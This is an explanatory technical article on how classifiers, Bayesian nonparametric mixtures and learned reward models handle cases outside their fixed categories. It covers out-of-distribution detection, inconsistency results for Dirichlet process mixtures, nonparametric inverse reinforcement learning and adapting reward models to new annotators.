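# Learning systems that must invent new categories, and the risks for reward models

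## Fixed categories, new cases and learned rewards

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. Most are closed-set classifiers, meaning that the designers fix the list of categories before training and the program must place every input in one of them. Reward models, which are newer, are learned functions that score the behaviour of a robot or a language model. They are usually fitted to human judgements, and developers use the scores to train the system or to select its outputs. A reward model has no list of categories, but it too learns from a limited set of examples and returns a score for every input. Statisticians, computer-vision researchers, roboticists and language-model developers have all worked on what such systems should do with a case that fits nothing in their design.

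### A classifier with two labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The network first computes a raw score for each category, called a logit. Suppose the airplane gets a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

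P(cat) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 54.6 / 57.3 ≈ 0.95

The output is 95% cat and 5% dog. "Airplane" gets no probability, because the probabilities must sum to one over the two categories on the list. Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 40 and 37 would give the same 95%, as would −4 and −7. It discards the overall level of the scores, which might have indicated that the picture resembled neither animal. The 95% is best read as the probability that the picture shows a cat, given that it shows either a cat or a dog.

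A network trained only to separate cats from dogs can classify an airplane as a cat because it learns whatever properties separate the two animals. An airplane may share some of those properties with cats while looking nothing like one.

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all answers, labels or reward functions that it can represent and choose among. Misspecification means that the truth lies outside this set. More data of the same kind does not fix the problem, because training only picks the best member of the set.

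Even a learner that reasons carefully with probabilities can become confident in a wrong hypothesis when the true one is not on its list. For example, a Bayesian learner might start with two equally likely hypotheses, both wrong, and see data that has a probability of one in ten under the true explanation. The same data has a probability of one in a million under the first hypothesis and one in a hundred million under the second. Both hypotheses fit terribly, but Bayes' rule divides by the total over the listed hypotheses, much as softmax does, so the first ends up with a probability of 99%. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make this criticism of robots that keep a full probability distribution over what a person might want. The distribution is calculated as if one of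 the listed hypotheses must be right, so a high probability does not show that any of them is.

### New classes and new appearances

A class is known if it was among the training labels and unknown otherwise. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The term OOD covers two different situations.

In a semantic shift, the input belongs to an unknown class, like the airplane, so the classifier's list contains no right answer. In a covariate shift, the input belongs to a known class but its appearance has changed, as with a cartoon cat or a cat in bad light. The right answer is still on the list, and the classifier should find it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes because they require different warnings. A system that encounters its first bicycle should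 flag an unknown concept. At nightfall, the same system may encounter only familiar things, and it should then warn that its accuracy will probably drop.

Many detectors try to flag only inputs from classes that were absent from the training data. *COOkeD* (2025) describes one such detector for images, and counts a badly lit cat as in-distribution because cats are a known class. It also separates near-OOD inputs, which differ from the training images only in class, from far-OOD inputs, which also look different and are easier to detect. By that standard, the airplane is an easy case and a fox would be harder.

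A detector usually gives each input a score, and an engineer picks a threshold above which the system rejects the input. A lower threshold catches more airplanes but also rejects more cats. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unknown inputs that the detector catches against the share of known inputs that it wrongly rejects, as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random unknown input scores higher than a random known one. If three airplanes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 while two cats score 0.5 and 0.2, the airplane scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a detector that scores every unknown input above every known one has an AUROC of 1.

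Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard detector could pick out dogs by how far the network's features for them lay from its features for the training classes. The AUROC was only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had never required the network to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

### Rewards from comparisons

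Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models collect comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train a second model, the policy model, to obtain high reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the final internal state into a single number r.

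The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to the raters' choices. It assigns each item a hidden strength p and supposes that a beats b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e to the power r gives the form in common use:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward, which is equivalent to softmax over the two rewards. A response with reward 4 therefore beats a response with reward 1 with 95% probability, the same figure as in the cat and dog example.

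Fitting minimises a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.05 if the rater chose the response with reward 4, and about 3.05 if the rater chose the other. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

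The zero point of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt. Zhao shows that adding any constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Rewards can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but a reward of 4 does not indicate whether a response is good. Ranking is enough for some purposes. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking, which any increasing transformation of the true reward does. But ranking is not enough for deciding when to distrust the score, because the basic model has no outcome for "both are bad" or "this comparison makes no sense".

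The other consequence is that whoever chooses the comparison pairs decides, often unintentionally, which distinctions the reward model can learn. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse distinctions, such as format or refusal, and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. If the pairs are nearly identical, the labels become noisy and expensive.

### Rewards from features

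Roboticists commonly write the reward as a weighted sum. A feature is a measured or learned property of the situation, such as the distance from a cup to a laptop, the height of the cup above the table or the speed of the arm. Write φ₁ to φₖ for the totals of k such features along a path and θ₁ to θₖ for how much the person cares about each. Then

R(path) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

The robot must infer the weights from demonstrations or corrections. It assumes that people are noisily rational: the probability that a person demonstrates a given path grows exponentially with the path's reward, so poor paths are less likely than good ones but still possible. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) explains why such a simple form of reward is still used. A robot that adapts to its user on the spot gets very little data, so it can learn only if the space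 of possible rewards has few dimensions.

A fixed set of features causes problems when a relevant one is missing. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who pushes a robot's arm down because cups should stay close to the table, while the robot's reward has no term for distance to the table. Two paths with the same feature totals receive the same reward whatever the weights, so if they differ only in height above the table, no amount of pushing will teach the robot to prefer the lower one. The robot will still adjust the weights on the features it has, and may change its behaviour in ways the person did not ask for.

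Demonstrations can also fail to teach a robot how much a feature matters, even when the feature is already on its list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person demonstrating how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. Distance to the laptop is on the robot's list, but the person may not care about it, or may care but have been busy with the cup, and the demonstrations fit both explanations equally well. The paper models this by multiplying each feature's weight θᵢ by an attention term βᵢ. When βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ gives the demonstrations nearly the same likelihood, so the data cannot determine θᵢ. Standard methods treat the variation as evidence that the person does not care, and the deployed robot passes uncomfortably close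 to the laptop.

Designers no longer have to write every feature by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that features can also be learned from data or extracted from a large language model. But its method still starts with a ready-made list of candidate features.

### What a designer can fix too early

The examples so far involve three things that can be fixed before all the cases have appeared: the list of labels, the list of features and the set of reward functions.

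A missing label is the most visible problem with fixed categories, and often the easiest to fix. If an image classifier has no category for airplanes, someone can collect pictures of airplanes, add an output and retrain it.

A missing feature is a more serious problem than a missing label, because adding the label may not work without the feature. In the network whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, a new "dog" output would have confused many dogs with cats unless the layers beneath it had also changed. Feature lists can also contain the wrong features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* distinguishes lists that omit something relevant from lists that track something irrelevant and lists at the wrong level of abstraction, such as a feature for laptops when the user is worried about electronics in general.

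The set of reward functions a robot can learn may be too small even when it includes every relevant feature. Suppose a user wants a full cup kept low but does not mind an empty cup held high. A robot that measures both height and fullness cannot express this preference as a weighted sum of the two, because the weight on height is the same for full and empty cups. Rewards learned from comparisons have a different limit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model assumes transitive preferences, meaning that someone who prefers a to b and b to c will tend to prefer a to c, and that real preferences violate this assumption. If most raters prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a, giving each option a single score cannot reproduce all three majorities.

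What a scalar reward model for language can distinguish depends on its internal features and the comparisons it was fitted to, even though it has no label list and a large neural network can represent an enormous range of functions. Zhao describes two answers to a medical question, where the rater prefers a more cautious one that acknowledges uncertainty over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice does not reveal how much the rater valued caution and how much concision. If cautious answers are also longer throughout the data, a reward for caution and a reward for length fit equally well, and they differ only on responses unlike those the raters compared. Training a policy model tends to produce such responses, and the evidence of reward-model failure comes from them.

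### Unknown unknowns

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, gave a well-known account of the problem in his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The printed version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), separates known unknowns, the uncertain quantities that a system's model represents, from unknown unknowns, the aspects of the world that the model leaves out. Dietterich uses this distinction to divide the field's history into three periods. Until the early 1980s, researchers worked on fully specified worlds such as chess. From about 1980, they learned to handle known unknowns with probability theory, for instance in medical diagnosis. He thought a third period, of unknown unknowns, had just begun.

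Dietterich gives two reasons not to build a complete model. First, nobody can list every precondition of an action. For example, a car won't start without fuel and a charged battery, but it also won't start with a potato in the tailpipe. Second, a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. Error grows roughly with the ratio of model complexity to training data, so a model of everything would need an impossible number of examples.

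Dietterich's own example was a classifier for stream insects, which biologists count to judge the health of fresh water. His team trained it on 54 groups of insects from the Pacific Northwest, and it was about 90% accurate. Real samples from a net also contain leaves, twigs and other species, but the classifier assigned every image to one of the 54 groups, so it would label even a twig as an insect. The team tried rejecting low-confidence predictions. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system wrongly rejected over 20% of the known insects and accepted over 20% of the novel objects, which Dietterich called unacceptably high. In a test on images of letters, with only A and B as known classes, a separate anomaly detector did better than a confidence rule, but it had to reject half of the familiar letters to accept fewer than 5% of the new ones.

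Eight years after the address, Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) described what had changed. It distinguishes four regions: the task, the part of the world that the system's features can represent, the part its designers know about, and everything possible. In a narrow system such as the insect classifier, the features cover only the task. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, have features that cover nearly everything people know about. A Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, would still be new to such a model, but the model should have features that distinguish it from familiar vehicles. Dietterich warns, however, that the learned knowledge may be unreliable, and better features do not add new labels to a given classifier's list.

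### The order of the work

A system can use a new category only if its model can add one. In Bayesian nonparametric models, the number of categories grows with the data. The system must then recognize when an input belongs to no known class, which is the problem addressed by open-set recognition and OOD detection. He, Liu and Han (2025) observe in *Category Discovery* that these methods only flag an input as unknown, whereas category discovery also groups the unknown inputs into coherent new classes.

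Rewards need a similar sequence of steps. Researchers have to establish where reward models fail on unfamiliar tasks and behaviour, then find what a reward leaves out and add it. Finding it takes time, and a robot or a policy model may have to act in the meantime under a reward that might not apply. If the reward consists of written criteria, developers can also add new ones during training. Both sequences apply to classifiers that screen for harm or cheating, since these work from a list of known offences and their output can decide what a model is allowed to do.

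## Models whose number of categories grows with the data

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. If the prior covers only ten categories, no amount of data will produce an eleventh. In 1973 the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced the Dirichlet process, a prior with no upper limit on the number of categories. It is easiest to understand through the Chinese restaurant process, a rule for sorting observations one at a time.

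### The Chinese restaurant process

Picture a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Customers are observations and tables are categories. The first customer takes any table. After n customers have sat down, the next one follows this rule:

P(join a table with m people) = m / (n + a)

P(start a new table) = a / (n + a)

The table sizes add up to n, so the probabilities add up to one. The number a is the concentration parameter, and a larger a produces more tables.

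The rule comes from a model with a fixed number of categories, K, in unknown proportions. The standard prior for such proportions, a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, has the same effect as adding a/K imaginary observations to every category. After n real observations, a category with m members therefore has probability (m + a/K) / (n + a) of receiving the next one. If t categories have members, the K − t empty ones together have probability a(1 − t/K) / (n + a). As K grows without limit, the first expression approaches m / (n + a) and the second approaches a / (n + a), even though the probability of any particular empty category approaches zero.

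The order of arrival makes no difference to the probability of a grouping. With a = 1 and three observations, suppose the first two share a table and the third sits alone. The probability is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If the first and third share a table and the second sits alone, it is again 1 × 1/2 × 1/3. In general, a grouping into t tables of sizes m₁ to mₜ has probability

aᵗ × (m₁ − 1)! × … × (mₜ − 1)! / [a(a + 1)…(a + n − 1)]

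which depends only on the sizes. An algorithm can therefore remove any observation and reseat it as if it had come last.

Observation number i starts a new category with probability a / (a + i − 1), so the expected number of categories is the sum of these probabilities. With a = 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 after 100 observations and 7.5 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the data adds only about 2.3 categories. The probability of a new category never reaches zero, but after a million observations it is about one in a million.

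### From seating plan to mixture model

The restaurant rule groups observations but does not describe the groups. The Dirichlet process adds a description for each table, drawn from a base distribution that the designer chooses. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) defines a Dirichlet process as a random probability distribution. For any division of the space of possible values into a finite set of regions, the probabilities of those regions follow a Dirichlet distribution, and their averages are the probabilities that the base distribution gives the same regions. The parameter a works like a number of prior observations, so with a = 1 the base distribution counts as much as one data point.

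Every draw from a Dirichlet process puts all its probability on a list of separate points, even if the base distribution is continuous. Observations can therefore land on the same point, which makes them members of one category. Jayaram Sethuraman later showed how to build the list by breaking a stick of length one. Each step breaks off a random fraction of what remains, 1/(1 + a) on average, and attaches a draw from the base distribution to that piece. The steps continue forever. With a = 1, the pieces average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

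Real measurements rarely repeat exactly, so in practice statisticians use a Dirichlet process mixture. In this model, a draw from the base distribution gives a category's parameters, such as its mean, and the category's observations are drawn from a distribution with those parameters. Statisticians distinguish a component, which is one of the distributions in the model, from a cluster, which is the set of observed points that came from one component. A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, but only finitely many of them produce clusters in a finite dataset.

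To place a new point x, the model multiplies the restaurant probabilities by how well each option predicts the point:

weight of an existing cluster = m × (density of x in that cluster)

weight of a new cluster = a × (density of x averaged over the base distribution)

Dividing by the total gives probabilities. Suppose that 99 points already form a cluster with variance 1 and a known mean of 0, that a = 1, and that the base distribution draws the means of new clusters from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100. A point from a new cluster then has variance 100 + 1 = 101 when the cluster's mean is unknown.

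For a point at 3, the existing cluster has weight 99 × 0.00443 = 0.439 and a new cluster has weight 0.038, so the point starts a new cluster with probability 0.038 / 0.477, or about 8%. For a point at 5, the existing cluster's weight falls to 0.00015 while the new cluster's hardly changes, at 0.035, so the probability of a new cluster is about 99.6%. A point at about 3.7 is equally likely to join the existing cluster or start a new one.

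These figures depend on two numbers that the designer picked:

| Setting | New cluster for a point at 3 | New cluster for a point at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, variance of new means 100 | 8% | 99.6% |
| a = 10, variance of new means 100 | 46% | 99.96% |
| a = 1, variance of new means 10,000 | 0.9% | 96% |

In the last row, spreading the base distribution very widely makes new clusters less likely near the old one, because the same total probability covers a much larger range. This is a little counterintuitive, since a designer might choose a wide distribution in order to be open-minded.

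Real problems don't come with a first cluster, so the usual algorithm, Gibbs sampling, starts from an arbitrary grouping. It removes one point, reassigns it at random using the weights above, and moves on to the next. After many sweeps through the data, the groupings it visits approximate the posterior, the probability distribution over groupings given the data.

### What a new category can look like

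Every new cluster in the example is a normal distribution with variance 1, somewhere on the same line. The model can add as many of these as the data call for, but it cannot add anything else. If an unusual object differs from the others in colour and the data record only length, the model has no way to represent the difference. Likewise, a mixture model fitted to the features of the earlier image network, which overlapped for dogs and cats, would put many dogs into the cat cluster. (Category-discovery methods with neural networks try to learn better features along with the groups.)

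The "new cluster" option also does not cover everything the model cannot explain. In the example, a point at 50 would lie about five standard deviations out even for a new cluster, but the old cluster would fit it far worse. As with the two bad hypotheses earlier, the model would assign nearly all its probability to the less bad option, a new cluster. A designer can make the hypothesis space much larger by choosing a richer base distribution, with varying widths or more dimensions, but the space will still contain only what that distribution can generate.

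The Pitman-Yor process extends the Dirichlet process with a second parameter, the discount d, between 0 and 1. After n observations in t categories, the next observation joins a category of size m with probability (m − d) / (n + a), where a is the concentration parameter, and starts a new category with probability (a + dt) / (n + a). Each new category therefore makes further new ones more likely. With a = 1 and d = 0.5, the expected number of categories is about 21 after 100 observations and 69 after 1,000, compared with 5.2 and 7.5 for the Dirichlet process with the same a. This suits data in which rare categories keep appearing.

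The Indian buffet process resembles the Chinese restaurant process but adds features instead of categories. Customers stand for observations and dishes for features, and each customer can take several dishes from an endless buffet. Customer i takes each dish that m earlier customers took with probability m/i, then tries a random number of new dishes, averaging a/i. An animal can be both striped and aquatic, so a handful of features can describe many kinds of animal without a separate category for each. The process generates only a yes-or-no table of which observations have which features, so the designer must still specify how a feature changes the observations, for instance by adding a vector drawn from another base distribution. The features are therefore new only in a limited sense, and the robotics work described below tends to restrict them further.

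### Miller and Harrison's proof

People often fit these models to find out how many categories there are. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) describes a conservation study of 216 impalas from two subspecies in southern Africa. Other researchers reanalysed the data with software that uses a Dirichlet process mixture to infer the number of populations. Biologists have since used the same software on sardines, geckos and avocados, and officials may rely on such counts when deciding what to protect. However, collecting more data does not guarantee that the count will become correct.

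Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, prove this for a simple case. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model uses normal components with variance 1, draws their means from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and sets a = 1. The right answer is one cluster, which the model can represent exactly.

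The proof compares "all n points together" with "one point alone and the rest together". By the grouping formula, the first arrangement has prior probability (n − 1)!/n!, which is 1/n. The second has probability 1/(n(n − 1)) for each choice of the lone point, and there are n choices, so its total is 1/(n − 1). Before any data, the two are almost equally probable, however large n is.

Splitting off a point also lowers the probability of the data only slightly, by a factor of at most about 1.41. The unknown mean of a cluster of size s contributes a factor of 1/√(s + 1) to that probability. This factor is almost the same for the big cluster with or without the extra point, and it is 1/√2 for the lone point. A convexity argument shows that the remaining terms, which measure how well the cluster means fit, can favour the single cluster by at most a factor that tends to one.

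For convenience the proof labels the clusters first and second, and it counts only the cases in which the lone point comes first, which halves the prior total. The ratio of two clusters to one is then at least 1/2 × 1/√2, or about 0.354, in the limit. So the posterior probability of a single cluster can be at most

1 / (1 + 0.354) ≈ 0.74

Counting both orders would lower the bound to 0.59. In either case the probability cannot approach one.

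The second half of the paper shows that the probability of one cluster goes to zero. The model can split off any number of points k, not just one. After a suitable rescaling, the splits of size k add about 1/(2k) to the support for two clusters, while the support for one cluster stays bounded. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + … grows without limit, so the support for two clusters eventually exceeds the support for one by any margin. The sum grows very slowly, though, so the theorem gives no reason to expect severe errors at ordinary sample sizes.

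Miller and Harrison argue that the extra clusters come mainly from how the restaurant rule distributes table sizes, rather than from the growth in the number of tables with n. Given that there are two clusters, the prior probability of sizes m and n − m is proportional to 1/(m(n − m)), which favours very uneven splits. With 1,000 points in two clusters, the smaller cluster has a single member 13% of the time and ten members or fewer 39% of the time. A model with this prior therefore tends to add a few tiny clusters.

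Miller and Harrison's general theorem covers Dirichlet and Pitman-Yor mixtures with many common component families, including multivariate normal, exponential and gamma distributions, as long as the designer fixes the parameters in advance. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to a broader class of priors and to some finite approximations that software uses in place of the infinite model. The model's estimated density still converges to the true density, because the extra components can have negligible weight. Miller and Harrison think the mistake is to treat the number of clusters as a fact about the population, and they do not regard these results as a defect in the Dirichlet process.

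### Remedies, and how much the problem matters

The direct remedy is to treat the number of components as one more unknown. A mixture of finite mixtures draws the number of components from a prior on 1, 2, 3 and so on, then draws the proportions and parameters of those components. Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that the posterior for such a model settles on the true number if the components have the right shape. These models had a reputation for being awkward to fit, but *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) removed most of that difficulty by deriving a restaurant rule for them. A new point joins a cluster of size m with weight m + γ, where γ is a parameter of the prior on proportions, or starts a new cluster with a weight that depends on the prior over the number of components. Software for Dirichlet process mixtures therefore needs only small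 changes to fit these models.

This rule is much less likely to open a new category late. Suppose the first 1,000 observations all belong to one cluster. With γ = 1 and the prior from Miller and Harrison's simulations, under which each further component is 10% less likely than the one before, the next observation starts a new cluster with a prior probability of about two in a million. Under the Chinese restaurant process with a = 1, the probability is about one in a thousand. The lower probability is correct for a population with a fixed number of groups, but it may be a drawback for a system that is likely to keep meeting new kinds of cases. Miller and Harrison expect the Dirichlet process to do better when the data come from infinitely many components.

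Another option is to keep the Dirichlet process and learn its concentration parameter a from the data. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that a prior on a can restore convergence to the right number of categories, because the posterior for a then shrinks toward zero. Their main theorem requires the components to have bounded range and to be far enough apart that they do not overlap. For normal components, they prove convergence only when all the data points are identical, so the proofs cover almost none of the cases in which people use the method.

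A more recent result, in Ascolani's *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (2026), makes the original problem look less serious. It applies to data from K true components of the shape the model assumes. If a is large enough, the number of clusters grows like the logarithm of n, so it certainly exceeds K. But the share of observations outside the first K components in the stick-breaking order shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so a hundred times more data cuts it roughly tenfold. The model ends up with K big clusters, one for each true component, and some very small ones. Ascolani concludes that the number of groups is a peculiar way to summarise a clustering.

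All of these results assume that the components have the right shape, and this assumption causes more trouble than the choice of prior. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, study the mixture of finite mixtures, the supposed remedy, when the true groups differ from the normal or other shape the designer chose. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on densities that closely match the true one. For any k, no mixture of at most k components of the wrong shape can match it arbitrarily closely. So the posterior probability of every finite number of components eventually falls to zero, even if the shapes are only slightly wrong. For example, a banana-shaped group will be covered by two normal clusters, then five, then more as the data show its outline in greater detail.

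Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, tested what this means at realistic sample sizes. They generated 50 datasets of 500 points and 50 of 10,000 from four normal clusters, the smallest of which held 1% of the points. With the right component shapes, Dirichlet process mixtures modestly overestimated the number of clusters. Analysts usually report a single representative grouping rather than the whole posterior, and the number of clusters in that grouping depended heavily on the method used to pick it. A method that minimises the average distance to the sampled groupings, measured by variation of information, found exactly four clusters in all 50 of the larger datasets. Another common method found 161 clusters in one dataset.

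They then fitted models that assumed no correlation between the two coordinates, although one of the true clusters had such a correlation. Even the best summary usually had seven clusters, whichever prior they used. In one grouping they examined, four components covered the single correlated cluster. Cleaning up the tiny clusters did not help, because these extra clusters were large.

Discarding tiny clusters removes false alarms, but it can also remove new categories, because they begin as tiny clusters too. The 1% cluster in the simulation survived because it was compact and lay far from the others. The same cleanup could easily discard a new category that started close to a large cluster.

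### Inferring how many rewards there are

The same methods can group people by what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, as in the earlier examples of robots that learn feature weights from demonstrations. Most such algorithms assume that every demonstration comes from the same reward. If half of a group of drivers care about speed and the other half about comfort, these algorithms infer an average reward that describes neither half.

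*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes early attempts to learn several rewards from demonstrations. One method estimated a separate reward for every demonstration without grouping them. Another grouped them but required the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim (2012) removed that requirement with a Dirichlet process mixture, which groups demonstrated paths by reward function. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) takes the same approach when the number of rewards is unknown. A path joins an existing group with a weight equal to the group's size times the probability of that path under the group's reward. It starts a new group with a weight equal to the concentration parameter a times the path's probability under a freshly drawn reward. The algorithm alternates between assigning paths and updating the rewards, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018)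 describes as continuing until both stabilise.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) tested a version of Choi and Kim's method on a 10-by-10 grid containing coloured objects. The reward was a weighted sum of 16 given features recording the colours of the nearest objects. They simulated two kinds of expert, one that liked being near red objects and avoided blue ones and another with the opposite tastes, and generated ten paths of 20 steps from each. With a = 5, the expected number of groups among 20 paths under the prior alone is between eight and nine. After 500 sweeps, the algorithm had converged on two groups.

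The adjusted Rand index measures how well a grouping agrees with the true one. It is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random groupings. The method scored 1.000 and the baseline 0.000, but the baseline fits a single reward to everybody, so its score had to be 0. The comparison shows only that a method able to form groups can beat one that cannot.

The successful run also looks fragile. The researchers tried five values of a in separate runs that stopped after 300 sweeps. Each value produced three or four groups, with an index between 0.46 and 0.67. The researchers attribute the difference to the shorter runs.

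It is also unclear whether the method recovered the rewards in addition to the groups. With all the weight vectors scaled to length one, the average distance between a true vector and the nearest recovered one was 1.355. Two perpendicular vectors of length one are 1.414 apart, so by this measure the recovered weights were nearly unrelated to the true ones. The single-reward baseline did slightly better, at 1.194. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so the recovered rewards may still have predicted the paths well. The grid contained no blue objects, for example, so any weight on blue had no effect and the "blue-lover" simply avoided red.

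With a third kind of expert, which liked black objects, the index fell to 0.58. Katupilla and Lakshminath searched 20 random grids for one that contained red, blue and black objects together and found only one, on which the algorithm scored 0.48. They state that the algorithm identified three groups in every run, but they also report that on this second grid it held three groups only briefly and kept merging two of them. Their explanation, that the blue-lovers and black-lovers often took similar paths, is convincing. No prior can separate two people with different preferences if they have behaved alike in every situation observed so far. The coffee-carrying demonstrations in the previous section had the same weakness.

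This test provides very little evidence about robots or language models, because it used simulated experts on a toy grid and the researchers supplied all 16 features. An Indian buffet process could in principle let the feature list grow too. But *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) notes that an earlier use of the process in inverse reinforcement learning started with known features and inferred only which ones mattered. Teaching a robot a feature missing from its list requires other methods.

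### New kinds of annotator

Language-model developers face a similar problem with annotators, the people who compare responses. They could train one reward model per type of annotator, but they would need to know the types beforehand and retrain when a new one appeared. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) instead trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a new person's next choice from a few of their earlier comparisons, without retraining. In the paper's theory, each person's reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and the weights differ from person to person. Because the weights can vary continuously, the model can adapt to someone who belongs to no existing type.

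They find that the simple network they analyse cannot recover a person's weights from choices alone. The network averages the feature differences in the examples, each with a plus or minus sign set by the choice, and then applies a fixed linear map. Suppose there is one feature and the two responses always differ by one unit of it. A person with weight θ then produces an average of tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1, 0.76 for a weight of 2 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. To recover these weights, the network would have to multiply the averages by 2.2, 2.6 and 4.1 respectively, but its fixed map has only one multiplier, however many examples it is given.

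Their solution is to record how long each person takes to decide, since people choose faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the difference in reward, so the relationship is linear and has the same multiplier for everyone.

Sun and colleagues call adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a single layer with a linear map. In the one-feature example, each average corresponds to exactly one weight, so a network that could undo the curve would recover the weight. Their experiments do suggest that a larger network has trouble too. On simulated data, GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 92.5% of choices for familiar kinds of people but only 69.4% for new kinds. With response times added to the training, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%.

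The gains were smaller with real people. When 42 participants chose between pairs of risky food options, using response times raised accuracy for a new group from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

The method also assumes that everyone's preferences use the same known features. In the food experiment, the features came from the participants' earlier ratings of each item. The network can adapt to a person who weighs the features in a way it has never seen, but not to someone who cares about something the features leave out. This is much the same limit as that of the Dirichlet process, whose new categories all come from the base distribution.

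Developers may also have good reasons to keep the number of groups fixed. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) clusters robot users by their good-or-bad ratings of short stretches of movement and trains one reward model and one policy for each cluster. The company that deploys the robots chooses the number of clusters, K. One example in the paper is the powered exoskeleton, which US regulators treat as a medical device. Each additional policy needs its own validation, so a model that added groups in response to the data would keep adding validation work. Pooling ratings from similar users also helps when each person gives only a few noisy ones. In simulated locomotion tasks, Kim and colleagues report better results with clustering than with a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

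With a fixed number of clusters K, the grouping step is a closed-set classifier of users, so a user whose ratings fit none of the clusters still gets the policy of the closest one.

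## Detecting an input that belongs to no known category

Engineers can keep a classifier's list of categories fixed and still let it refuse a case. Open-set recognition does this in four steps: train the classifier on the known classes, choose a formula that gives each new input a novelty score, pick a threshold, and reject every input that scores above it. *Open Horizons* (2025) writes the rule as

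output = the class with the highest logit, if s(x) ≤ τ

output = "unknown", if s(x) > τ

where s(x) is the novelty score of input x and τ is the threshold.

Engineers can choose τ without examples of unknown classes. They often score known inputs held back from training and set τ at, say, the 95th percentile of their scores, so that the system wrongly rejects about 5% of known inputs. But they can't tell from known inputs what share of unknown inputs the system will catch.

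### Three novelty scores

The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − max P(k | x)

Researchers call this method maximum softmax probability. The question it answers is whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give.

The energy score uses the logits z₁ to z_K directly:

E(x) = −log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

The sum inside the logarithm is the total that softmax divides by, so energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. High energy means that no known class has a high logit. The question is therefore whether there is little evidence for any known class. For the earlier classifier of cats and dogs, the two scores can disagree:

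| Logits for cat and dog | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 95% | −4.05 |
| 4 and 4 | 50% | −4.69 |
| −4 and −7 | 95% | 3.95 |

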